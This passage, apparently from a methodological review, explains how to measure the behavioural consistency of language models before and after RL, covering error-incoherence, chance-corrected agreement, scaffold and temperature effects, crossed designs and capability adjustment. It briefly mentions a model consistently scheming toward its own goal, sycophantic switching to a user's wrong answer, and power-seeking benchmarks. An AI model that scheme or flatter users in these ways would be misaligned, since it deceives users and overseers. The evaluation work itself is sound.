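The researchers grouped questions by average reasoning length, and the groups with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence was also higher for tasks on which the agent took more actions. Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

The researchers sorted MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on easy and hard questions. Larger models were more accurate in every group, but on the hardest questions their variance fell more slowly than their bias, so error-incoherence rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. In the pass/fail formula, higher accuracy alone would raise error-incoherence, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that larger models behave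 more erratically.

In a third, synthetic experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that minimizes a quadratic function step by step. Each model learned to predict the optimizer's next move from the current position, then followed its own predictions from new starting points. Larger models got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Error-incoherence also grew with the number of steps. The smaller models eventually stalled, which stopped their variance from growing.

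Averaging several answers from o4-mini on GPQA reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. A scaffold that takes a vote among several attempts could therefore change a consistency score without changing the model.

### The dispute over what the ratio means

The measure's name caused much of the argument. Earlier versions of the paper called it "incoherence", which many readers took to mean that a model pursues no stable goal. Critics objected that a ratio of errors can't show this. A model with a tiny variance and a bias a thousand times smaller would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it hardly ever failed. A broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

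The ratio can also rise while both of its parts fall:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| After | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

In this invented case, the model's error falls by more than three quarters and its variance by two thirds. The last column increases only because the bias fell faster than the variance. A reader who saw only that column would wrongly conclude that the model had become more erratic.

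Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that this is what he and his colleagues meant to measure. Developers work hard to reduce total error but put hardly any effort into how the remaining error divides between bias and variance, so he thought it worth asking what the remaining failures will look like. He accepted that a constant wrong answer counts as coherent, and thought that consistent scheming by a model toward its own goal would show up as bias. He also thought error-incoherence had a complicated relationship with model size but a very robust one with task length. He and his colleagues later revised their summary to clarify that the measure does not cover the overall error rate or the consistency of a model's successful runs.

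His reply clarifies what the ratio is for, but makes it less useful for comparing training methods. Someone who asks whether RL makes behavior more consistent cares about successful runs as well as failures. For that question, it would be better to report bias and variance separately, along with accuracy, than to report their ratio.

The other main objection is that models reason longer about harder questions, so errors may vary because the questions are hard and not because the reasoning is long. Hägele and colleagues had anticipated this by splitting the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers had more erratic errors, though accuracy was similar in the two halves. Difficulty can't explain this difference because both halves contain answers to the same questions.

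Critics proposed another explanation for that result. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. Longer answers would then spread over more options because of how the question is built. The split rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it leaves open whether length causes the scatter, since nobody assigned the lengths at random. For example, a model may reason longer in the runs where it has already become confused.

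None of these experiments compares a model with and without an RL stage. They also vary the length of reasoning or action at test time, while the claim about long-horizon RL is about episode length during training. Training on long tasks may make a model steadier on both long and short tasks, even if it still fails more erratically on the long ones.

### When RL only narrows the output

Chance correction adjusts for accuracy but not for randomness in the output, which RL often reduces. RL raises the probability of attempts that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest. If the model uses one way of solving a task slightly more often than another, training also reinforces it more often. A reward for the right answer alone gives no credit for keeping a second method available, so the model's outputs tend to concentrate on a few patterns unless the developer adds a term to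 preserve variety. Entropy measures how spread out the outputs are. A 60/40 split between two options has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits.

Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect without any training. For a single choice between two options, dividing the temperature by four raises the odds to the fourth power. A model that asks for confirmation 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. At a quarter of the temperature, the odds become about 5 to 1, so the model asks 84% of the time. Agreement between runs rises from 52% to 72%, although the model's more likely choice is the same as before.

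κ rises as well. Suppose a model asks first 60% of the time in half the situations and 40% of the time in the other half, which gives a κ of 0.04. At a quarter of the temperature, κ is 0.45. At zero temperature it is 1, because the model now always follows preferences that were close to indifference.

A tester can check for this by varying the temperature of the checkpoint from before the RL stage:

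1. Sample each situation many times from both checkpoints, at several temperatures.
2. At each temperature, measure how often two runs of the same situation agree and how often the choices in two different situations match.
3. Compare the match between situations at temperatures where the two checkpoints have equal agreement between runs.

Suppose that before RL the model takes its preferred option 72% of the time and prefers the same option in 80% of the paired situations. Runs of the same situation then agree 60% of the time, and choices match across 56% of pairs. Lowering the temperature to about 0.4 raises agreement between runs to 85% and matching across pairs to 71%. After RL, at the ordinary temperature, runs also agree 85% of the time, but choices match across 78% of pairs. Narrower output would explain 15 points of the 22-point rise in matching across pairs. The other 7 points arise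 because the model now prefers the same option in 90% of pairs instead of 80%, a change that adjusting the temperature would not have produced.

The arithmetic simplifies what would happen in a real test. Temperature acts on each token, and a model that writes a page of reasoning before deciding makes hundreds of small choices first. Lowering the temperature may therefore change which decision it favors, and raising it far enough makes the text incoherent. The tester should measure the whole curve for each checkpoint instead of relying on the formula. The check also requires control over sampling, which rules out commercial reasoning models with a fixed temperature.

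### Scoring behavior that has no correct answer

A model's choice to ask for confirmation before a deletion can't be marked correct or incorrect. Agreement and κ still work if the tester records what the model did instead of whether it succeeded. In the formulas, pᵢ becomes the probability that the model asks first in situation i. Error-incoherence can't be calculated because it depends on bias, which is measured from a correct answer. For safety questions with free-text answers, Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and reported only how much these lists varied.

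A more general method needs only a way to score how similar two outputs are, from 0 to 1. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency as the average similarity over all pairs of outputs for the same task. The similarity score can be an exact match, a comparison of meaning, or a rating from another language model. This average needs a correction for chance too, because an assistant that opens every reply with the same polite paragraph will produce similar text whatever it decides. The tester can measure the average similarity between outputs from different tasks and use it as A₀ in the formula for κ. For a yes/no choice scored by exact match, this gives the same κ as before.

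To find out whether rewording a request changes behavior, the tester has to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. Raj and colleagues do this for sequences of actions. They add the average similarity among runs with the original wording to the average similarity among runs with the new wording, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two groups. For a yes/no choice with probabilities p and q under the two wordings, the result is 2(p − q)². A model that asks first 60% of the time under both wordings scores 0 because the wording made no difference, even though individual runs match only 52% of the time. A model that asks first 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other scores 0.72.

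### Why consistency across situations needs its own items

This method assumes that the two versions of a task mean the same thing, so that a perfectly consistent agent would do the same in both. Deleting records and sending a payment are different tasks that call for different actions, so the two transcripts will differ even if the model applies the same rule in both. A tester also can't infer from rewordings of one task how consistently a model will behave across such different tasks. Raj and colleagues found that agents which coped well with changes to the prompt were systematically brittle when the structure of the task changed.

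The tester therefore has to write situations that share the feature of interest and little else, and to decide beforehand which action counts as the same choice in each. Every situation also needs a control version without the feature. For the deletion, the control could be moving records to a folder from which anyone can restore them. For the payment, it could be scheduling a transfer that the user can cancel until the evening. Three invented models show why the controls matter:

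| Model | Asks before permanent deletion | Asks before restorable deletion | Asks before final payment | Asks before cancellable payment | Same choice in the two irreversible cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about nearly everything | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 86% |
| Follows the rule only for deletions | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the rule in both | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 82% |

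The first model is the most consistent by the last column, but it behaves the same whether or not a step is irreversible. Subtracting the control rate from the rate in the irreversible case gives the first model 0 points for both deletions and payments, the second 90 for deletions and 0 for payments, and the third 80 for both. Only the third has a disposition to ask before irreversible steps that carries over between deletions and payments. κ would not be a substitute for the controls, because it needs variation between situations and is close to meaningless for a model that asks almost everywhere.

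The second model may still score low either because it doesn't care about irreversible payments or because it doesn't realize that a payment is final. Asking it separately whether the payment can be undone helps distinguish the two, provided the question comes in a fresh session so that it doesn't prompt the behavior. Measures of goal-directedness that condition on capability go further by comparing what a model does toward a goal with what it is able to do.

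Narrower output can also enlarge the difference between a situation and its control, so the temperature check applies to these scores too. The number of situations limits the precision of the result more than the number of runs does. Thirty runs of the deletion task give a good estimate of how often the model asks before that deletion, but they count as one situation when the tester wants to know whether the habit extends to other situations. A tester with a fixed budget should usually add situations before adding runs.

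## Holding prompts, context and scaffold constant

A consistency score depends on the model, its prompts and the software it runs in, and changing only the software can change the score more than most training does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the model has to work out by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% in the Standard harness (scaffold) and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations.

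The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, so the full set of results gives a cleaner comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

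Astra's scores vary by 45 points across reasoning effort levels in one harness and by 3 in the other, partly because the second set of scores is close to the ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

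Scaffolds also change behavior that doesn't depend on skill. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on several safety benchmarks in different scaffolds. The scaffold had little effect on average, but its effect varied between benchmarks, by about three times the size of the average effect. The scaffold changed DeepSeek's score by 47.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It is therefore worth checking the scaffold's effect on a particular model and test even when the average effect is small.

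### What to fix, in order

The order matters because each setting limits the next. For example, the prompt affects how long the model reasons, which determines how large a response budget it needs.

1. Fix the prompt format. Write each situation once and give every checkpoint the same text. Record everything around it too, including the system prompt, the template, any worked examples and the required form of the answer.
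2. Fix the sampling settings, but test more than one temperature, because an equal temperature can suit one checkpoint better than another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their configurations ten times on 500 software-repair tasks. DeepSWE-preview is a model trained from Qwen3-32B with RL. In the scaffold used for that training, it solved 34.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 19.2% at zero, while Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% at its recommended 0.6 and 22.3% at zero. A tester who used only that scaffold would conclude that training helped at the recommended settings and did harm at zero. In a second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview was ahead at zero too, by 20.4% to 16.4%.
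3. Set the response budget, the number of tokens a model may write in one response, high enough that hardly any run reaches it.
4. Give every checkpoint the same context window and the same rule for a conversation that outgrows it. The scaffold can stop the run, drop the oldest messages or summarize them.
5. Provide the same tools, tool descriptions, permissions and limit on tool calls, and clear the memory between runs. If another model plays the user, keep that model fixed as well.
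6. Turn retries off, or log every attempt and score the first. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, so a scaffold that retried until the tests passed would report that figure instead of 34.4%. Retries can also erase a disposition. If a scaffold treats a request for confirmation as a failed attempt and tries up to three times, a model that asks 60% of the time will end up asking in only 22% of runs.
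7. Use one judge, meaning the person, program or model that decides what each transcript shows, and hide from it which checkpoint produced the transcript. Compare its verdicts with hand labels separately for each checkpoint, since an automated judge may misread a base model's loose text more often than an assistant's reply.

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, which Bjarnason and colleagues attribute to rounding and to how inference software groups requests. In one scaffold, two DeepSWE-preview runs of the same task typically diverged at token 5 with the recommended temperature and at token 56 with temperature zero. Such a difference can determine whether a run succeeds. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, then one searched a single file and failed while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

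### Prompt structure can raise consistency by itself

Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, raised consistency without changing any model's weights. They gave 12 recent models eight decision problems from student life, ten times each. The models answered freely in one condition, and in another they first sorted the information into facts, heuristics (their own inferences) and emotion (signals of value or priority). Lee and Park converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the ten answers lay to their average. Mean similarity was 0.960 when the models answered freely and 0.981 when they sorted the information first. If a tester gave one checkpoint a sorting prompt like this and another an open question, the gain would look like an effect of training.

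Part of such a gain can come from how similarity is measured. Asking only for JSON, a data format with named fields, raised similarity to 0.977, but this effect disappeared when Lee and Park removed the field names and punctuation that all the answers shared. The effect of sorting the information remained after the same correction.

More similar text doesn't guarantee more stable decisions. In another experiment, when the models filled in fields for time, place, participant, activity and object, similarity rose from 0.952 to 0.962, but the rate at which the chosen action differed between matched runs rose from 8% to 42%.

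The study covers only Korean-language student scenarios, and it measures how stable the answers were, not how good. The scores started near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise, and the effect did not appear with a second method of converting text into numbers. One author has applied for patents on the technique. The result still gives testers a reason to keep the structure of the prompt identical, as well as the wording of the situation.

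### Base models and chat templates

A base model given a chat template it was never trained on may continue the user's message, write both sides of the conversation or produce a web page. Its behavior then varies because of the prompt format.

Suppose a base model gives a readable decision in 60% of runs and asks for confirmation in 90% of those, so two readable runs agree 82% of the time. If the judge counts every unreadable run as not asking, the model appears to ask 54% of the time and agreement falls to 50%. A chat-tuned model with the same tendency to ask but no unreadable runs would seem far more consistent. The tester should report the share of readable runs separately rather than only dropping the unreadable ones, because situations that produce unreadable text may also be the ones in which the model's choices vary.

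One remedy is few-shot continuation, in which the prompt contains several finished examples and the model continues the pattern. This usually gives readable answers, but the examples also demonstrate the behavior under test. If every example shows asking before acting, the model may ask because it is copying, and if only half do, it may copy that mixture. The tester can vary which choices the examples show and measure how much the result changes.

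Scoring answer probabilities avoids free text altogether. The tester lists the possible answers, such as "ask first" and "go ahead", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. This has problems of its own:

- A longer answer tends to get a lower probability simply because it has more tokens.
- The model may assign almost all its probability to other text, so that a 70/30 preference rests on a tiny remainder.
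- The method records a choice made before any reasoning, so it can miss the effect of RL that taught a model to reason first.

The third remedy is to give all models the same neutral template, such as "Situation:" followed by "Response:". The text is then identical, but a chat-tuned model is tested outside the format it was trained on. If it asks for confirmation less often there, the comparison understates the effect of its training. None of the three remedies is free of bias, so a difference between a base and a chat-tuned model is more credible if it appears under at least two of them.

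Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* with the base and instruction-tuned checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B. They studied cases where a model answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user endorses it. Their usual prompt included a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", which relies on the model identifying who "I" is. For the base model, they instead wrote plain text with the question, four lettered options and the bare statement "The answer is (B)." The text ended with an unfinished "The answer is (" for the model to complete, and they compared its scores for the four letters. They also reran the instruction-tuned checkpoint with this wording but kept its chat template.

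The comparison covered attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The ten early heads that carried the stated opinion most strongly in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. For the ten strongest late heads, which retrieve the answer, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.118 and 0.117. Later training thus seems to have amplified the response to a stated opinion and left retrieval nearly unchanged.

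The prompts used the same wording for both checkpoints but not the same template. The template probably had no general effect, because the late heads were unchanged, but it could still have affected the early heads. Running the tuned checkpoint without its template would test this. Matching the wording also meant using a bare statement in a text, which is not quite the same as a user's opinion. The comparison measured internal effects, so it doesn't show which checkpoint's answers follow a user's opinion more often or more consistently.

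### Response caps and truncated context

RL often teaches a model to reason longer, so the same limit on response length can cut off far more runs after RL than before it. Suppose both checkpoints would ask for confirmation 90% of the time if they could finish, but the limit cuts off 2% of runs before RL and 30% after. Suppose also that the judge counts a run without a decision as not asking.

| Checkpoint | Runs cut off | Apparent rate of asking | Agreement between runs |
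|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 88% | 79% |
| After RL | 30% | 63% | 53% |

Without the cap, both would have an agreement of 82%. RL changed only the length of the model's reasoning, but the cap makes the model appear much less consistent. A cap can also raise the score. Some scaffolds carry out a default action when a response reaches the cap, so all the truncated runs agree with one another.

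The tester should report the share of truncated runs for every checkpoint in every situation. If a cap cuts off 5% of deletion runs and 40% of payment runs, a model that asks equally often in both will seem to ask mainly before deletions. If the shares differ, the tester should raise the cap and repeat the test. Where that is impossible, the tester can calculate the range of possible rates by counting all truncated runs first as asking and then as not asking. In the example, the rate after RL lies between 63% and 93%, which is too wide a range to support any conclusion about RL. Hägele and colleagues found that longer answers to the same question had more erratic errors, so discarding the truncated runs instead would probably make the checkpoint that reasons longer look more consistent than it is.

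Lost context is harder to notice because the run still ends normally. If the user says at the start never to delete anything without asking, and the scaffold later drops the oldest messages, the model may delete a file because it can no longer see the instruction. A checkpoint that writes more will lose the instruction sooner. The log should therefore also record each time the scaffold removed or summarized a message and each time a run reached its limit on tool calls.

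### Why a shared scaffold can favor one checkpoint

Even with all seven settings equal, the scaffold may be more familiar to one checkpoint than to another. During agentic RL, a model makes thousands of attempts with particular tools, message formats and memory rules, and training reinforces whatever works with them. A checkpoint from before that stage is first run with the scaffold during the test, so its behavior may vary because it gets tool calls wrong, regardless of its disposition.

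OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a model's score depended on how the harness handled context. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning left in the conversation, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after each action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages instead of dropping them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

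OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, though ARC Prize's later results for Astra also show a gain. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that treats every provider's models alike, and now reports results from both harnesses. Neither set of results shows how much of the gain came from the model's familiarity with the scaffold, since a scaffold that preserves more information could also help an unfamiliar model. Measuring this requires testing at least two models in the same two scaffolds.

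### Crossing checkpoints with scaffolds

In a crossed design, the tester runs every checkpoint in every scaffold. Suppose there are two checkpoints, taken just before and just after an RL stage, and two scaffolds, one new to both checkpoints and one used during that stage. The entries are invented consistency scores out of 100.

| Checkpoint | New scaffold | RL training scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
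| Before RL | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| After RL | 66 | 86 | 76 |
| Average | 63 | 75 | 69 |

The checkpoint effect is the difference between the row averages, 76 − 62 = 14 points. The scaffold effect is the difference between the column averages, 75 − 63 = 12 points. The checkpoint difference is 22 points in the training scaffold and 6 in the new one. The interaction, which measures how much the checkpoint difference depends on the scaffold, is therefore 22 − 6 = 16 points.

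A developer's announcement might compare the old checkpoint in a plain scaffold with the new one in its training scaffold, a difference of 86 − 60 = 26 points. RL adds 6 of those points in the plain scaffold, and the training scaffold adds 4 for the old checkpoint. The remaining 16 appear only when the RL-trained checkpoint runs in the training scaffold.

The interaction is so large that the average effect of 14 describes neither scaffold, so the tester should report both the 6 in the new scaffold and the 22 in the training scaffold. A company that will deploy the model in its training scaffold needs the 22. The 6 is more relevant to the claim that RL produces a general disposition, because such a disposition should persist when the tools change. Testing a third scaffold that is also new to both checkpoints would show whether the 6 is typical.

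*MedicalHarness* (2026) extends the calculation to many models and scaffolds. It writes each run's score as the overall mean plus a model effect, a scaffold effect, an interaction and the run's own deviation. It then sums the squared effects and calculates the share that involves the scaffold, either alone or through the interaction. In the example, that share is 51%, ignoring variation between runs. If each model runs only in its own scaffold, as on many leaderboards, no calculation can separate the model effect from the scaffold effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a similar point about scaffolds built for a single benchmark and relies on scaffolds shared between benchmarks to separate the effects.

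Bjarnason and colleagues' accuracy results happen to include a real crossed comparison. R2E-Gym is the scaffold in which DeepSWE-preview was trained, and nano-agent is the researchers' own minimal scaffold, which none of the models had met in training. At the recommended temperatures, the shares of tasks solved were:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

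DeepSWE-preview's lead is smaller in R2E-Gym (10.5 points) than in nano-agent (15.0 points), whereas it would be larger if familiarity dominated. The difference is too large to be noise between runs, so an effect of familiarity should be tested for rather than assumed. The scaffolds also differ in other ways that could hide a real advantage from familiarity. For example, R2E-Gym allows 100 tool calls and nano-agent allows 500. A third model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent, twice as many as DeepSWE-preview, but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym, where the two models were almost level.

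Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a simple difference. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about 9 full benchmark runs per agent, given typical variation between runs. An interaction is a difference between two differences, which doubles the variance, so detecting a 2-point interaction takes about 18 runs in each of the four cells.

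A base model often can't operate a tool-using scaffold at all. Its cell in the crossed design then contains mostly failed tool calls, so the interaction calculated from it is weak evidence about disposition. The design works best with checkpoints that can all use both scaffolds, such as one saved after SFT and another after the RL stage that followed.

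## Equalising capability between models with different histories

Models tested with identical prompts and scaffolds can still differ in skill. A developer can compare checkpoints from one training run, but a tester outside the lab often has only finished models, each with its own pretraining and later training. That tester can adjust for a capability score, give every model the same preparation, score each model relative to what it can do, or boost the weaker model at test time. Each method weakens some rival explanations for a difference in consistency but not others.

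### Adjusting for a general capability score

This method requires many models, each with a consistency score, scores on several ordinary benchmarks, and a label for whether it had RL. A regression estimates how much consistency differs between models with and without RL at the same capability. Matching estimates the same difference by pairing each RL-trained model with an equally capable one that had no RL.

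The capability score can come from a procedure that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used in *Safetywashing* to check whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its value on that combination, which captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark results. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capability and by safety score, with higher safety scores always meaning safer, and computed the correlation between the two rankings.

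Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Several safety benchmarks correlated with capability even more strongly, including ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge (82.2%), and TruthfulQA (81.2%). Tests of what a model tends to do correlated negatively with capability. The correlation was −66.8% for sycophancy, so more capable models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, and −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking choices in text games.

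How a score is calculated can matter more than what it is meant to measure. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways on the same questions. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. Researchers can still use the Brier score to compare calibration techniques on one model, but differences in the score between models mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

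A tester can run the same check on a consistency score before using it, but a low correlation with accuracy does not show that the score is independent of capability. Agreement between runs, for example, is high for both very weak and very strong models. If five models solve every task with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% respectively, the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy is zero, even though accuracy completely determines agreement. The tester should therefore also plot the score against accuracy.

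Correlations across a few dozen models are also unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure among 21 models. Among 19 newer models the correlation was +0.07, and across all 40 it was −0.16. Even if the first 21 models were independent draws, the 95% interval around −0.45 would run from about −0.74 to just below zero.

Models from one developer are not independent, because they share data, methods and often a base model. In one study, correlations within organizations varied in sign and averaged near zero. After the study adjusted safety for capability, the organization that made a model still had a large effect, with effect sizes of 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). Two models with equal capability scores can therefore behave differently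 because different companies trained them.

The loss of information from related models is easy to calculate. Suppose a tester has 24 models, four from each of six families, and the correlation between the consistency scores of two models in a family is 0.6. If each developer either used RL on all four models or on none, the 24 models carry about as much information about RL as

24 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 9

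independent models. The tester should treat the family as the unit when calculating uncertainty, and even then six families are very few. Adding more sizes of the same model would hardly help.

Matching on capability can also reverse the sign of RL's effect, as in the earlier worked example. It is safer to adjust for the amount of computation used in pretraining, which a tester can estimate as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The developer fixes this amount before RL starts, so adjusting for it removes none of RL's effect. But it doesn't account for differences in data quality, and developers of closed models rarely publish their parameter and token counts.

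Adjusting for capability makes it less likely that a consistency gap exists simply because RL-trained models are more competent, but it can introduce bias. The method is most useful for showing when evidence is weak. If the gap vanishes under every reasonable adjustment, the published comparison was weak evidence for an effect of RL. A gap that survives could still come from differences in pretraining, elicitation, scaffold, randomness of output or familiarity with the test.

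### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can fail a test because its training did not include that kind of question, even if it has the knowledge to answer. Train-before-test deals with this by training every model on the same relevant material just before the test, so each model is scored after equal preparation. The tester needs suitable training data and models with open weights.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every model was then fine-tuned on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps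 shrank to 0.5 points and were no longer statistically significant, because the older models gained far more from the fine-tuning.

A further experiment tested whether the adjustment could remove a difference with a known cause. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the larger older models on the task data, and at equal pretraining compute the copies beat the untuned older models by 8.6 and 22.3 points. Giving both groups the usual preparation then reduced each gap to 0.6 points. This supports using the method to correct for unequal practice on a task, but doesn't establish that it would correct differences in how models behave when no answer is right or wrong.

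On the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks, newer models had no significant advantage when the test compared the probabilities of possible completions, but they were well ahead when the same questions listed their options in the style of MMLU. A model with more practice at choosing between lettered options could therefore look more consistent on a multiple-choice test but no more consistent elsewhere.

Equal preparation also makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) prepared 61 base and instruction-tuned models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A capability score calculated after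 preparation would therefore depend less on which benchmarks the tester chose.

Many tests have no suitable training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replaced the fine-tuning with RL in two stages:

1. The model practices on one labeled example, with a reward for the correct answer. This teaches it the form of the task.
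2. The model answers the benchmark's own questions 32 times each, without the correct answers. The training procedure takes the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that match it.

They applied the procedure to the Qwen2.5-Math base models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and to versions that other groups had trained further for mathematical reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the tuned versions had led their base by 27.07 points on average. After the procedure the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the tuned ones. Versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a stronger model, kept their advantage. Results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, previously trained on mathematical text, followed the general pattern:

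| Benchmark | Base, before | RL-tuned, before | Gap | Base, after | RL-tuned, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.6% | 50.0% | 49.4 | 40.5% | 46.3% | 5.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1% | 14.7% | 14.6 | 9.6% | 12.5% | 2.9 |

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains from RLVR and SFT reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. The procedure may not account for the full size of the change in the table, because the scores from before it come from the original papers, which may have used different prompts, templates and response limits. The RL-tuned model's scores fell after extra practice on the test questions, which suggests that something besides practice had changed. The limit of 3,072 tokens on MATH500 answers could also have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

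The procedure does have practical advantages. On MATH500, the choice of the single labeled example changed accuracy by less than 1 point, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples from different sources gave results more than 16 points apart. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half the questions, the models scored nearly the same on both halves, so they had not merely adapted to the questions they were trained on.

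However, this preparation is badly suited to a study of consistency because it gives the base model RL, which leaves no model without RL in the comparison. Its second stage also rewards a model for agreeing with its own answers from other runs. When Wang and Heckel skipped the labeled example on a test of clinical diagnosis, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. A tester who measured only agreement would have rated it almost perfectly consistent, although its accuracy was 25.0%.

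Preparing a model with SFT avoids the reward for agreement but can still change the behavior under study. Examples in which an assistant completes every task without asking questions may teach a model not to ask before an irreversible step. The tester should therefore measure each model's behavior before and after preparation. Suppose a base model scores 55 for consistency and an RL-trained model scores 80. If preparation brings them to 78 and 81, the base model may have needed only practice with the format, or it may have learned the behavior from the examples. If preparation brings them to 57 and 58, it has probably overwritten what the second model learned from RL. The gap nearly closes in both cases, and the final scores alone would not show which model had changed.

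Repeating the preparation with different amounts of data helps to separate practice from new learning. Answers should become more readable after a few examples, while a newly taught disposition would probably keep growing with more examples. The preparation data should also leave out the feature under test. For a study of irreversible actions, the examples could cover searching, sorting and summarizing files.

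If the behavior passes these checks, equal preparation weakens the rival explanations that models differ in their familiarity with the test or that base models' capabilities are hard to elicit. It does little to rule out differences in pretraining or in the randomness of output. Wang and Heckel note that majority voting is poorly suited to tasks such as code generation, and they have not extended their method to agents that act over many steps.

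### Scoring a model against what it can do

A third method keeps the models as they are and changes the score. The tester measures what each model can do on the parts of a task, works out how well it would do on the whole task if it used all of that ability, and compares this with what it actually does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness in this way:

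GD = (E[Rπ] − E[Rπ₀]) / (max E[Rπ*] − E[Rπ₀])

R is the return, the total reward from a task, and E is its average. π is the model's actual behavior, and π₀ picks actions at random. The maximum is over every way of behaving, π*, open to an agent with the model's relevant capabilities. GD is 1 if the model makes full use of what it can do and 0 if it does no better than chance. A value above 1 means the tester underestimated the model's ability.

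Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Random pairs average 15 cm and the best pairs average 17 cm. One model can estimate heights perfectly but builds towers that average 16.4 cm. It gains 1.4 cm over random pairs out of a possible 2 cm, so its GD is 0.7. Another model estimates heights so poorly that it could average at most 16.2 cm, and it does, so its GD is 1 even though its towers are shorter.

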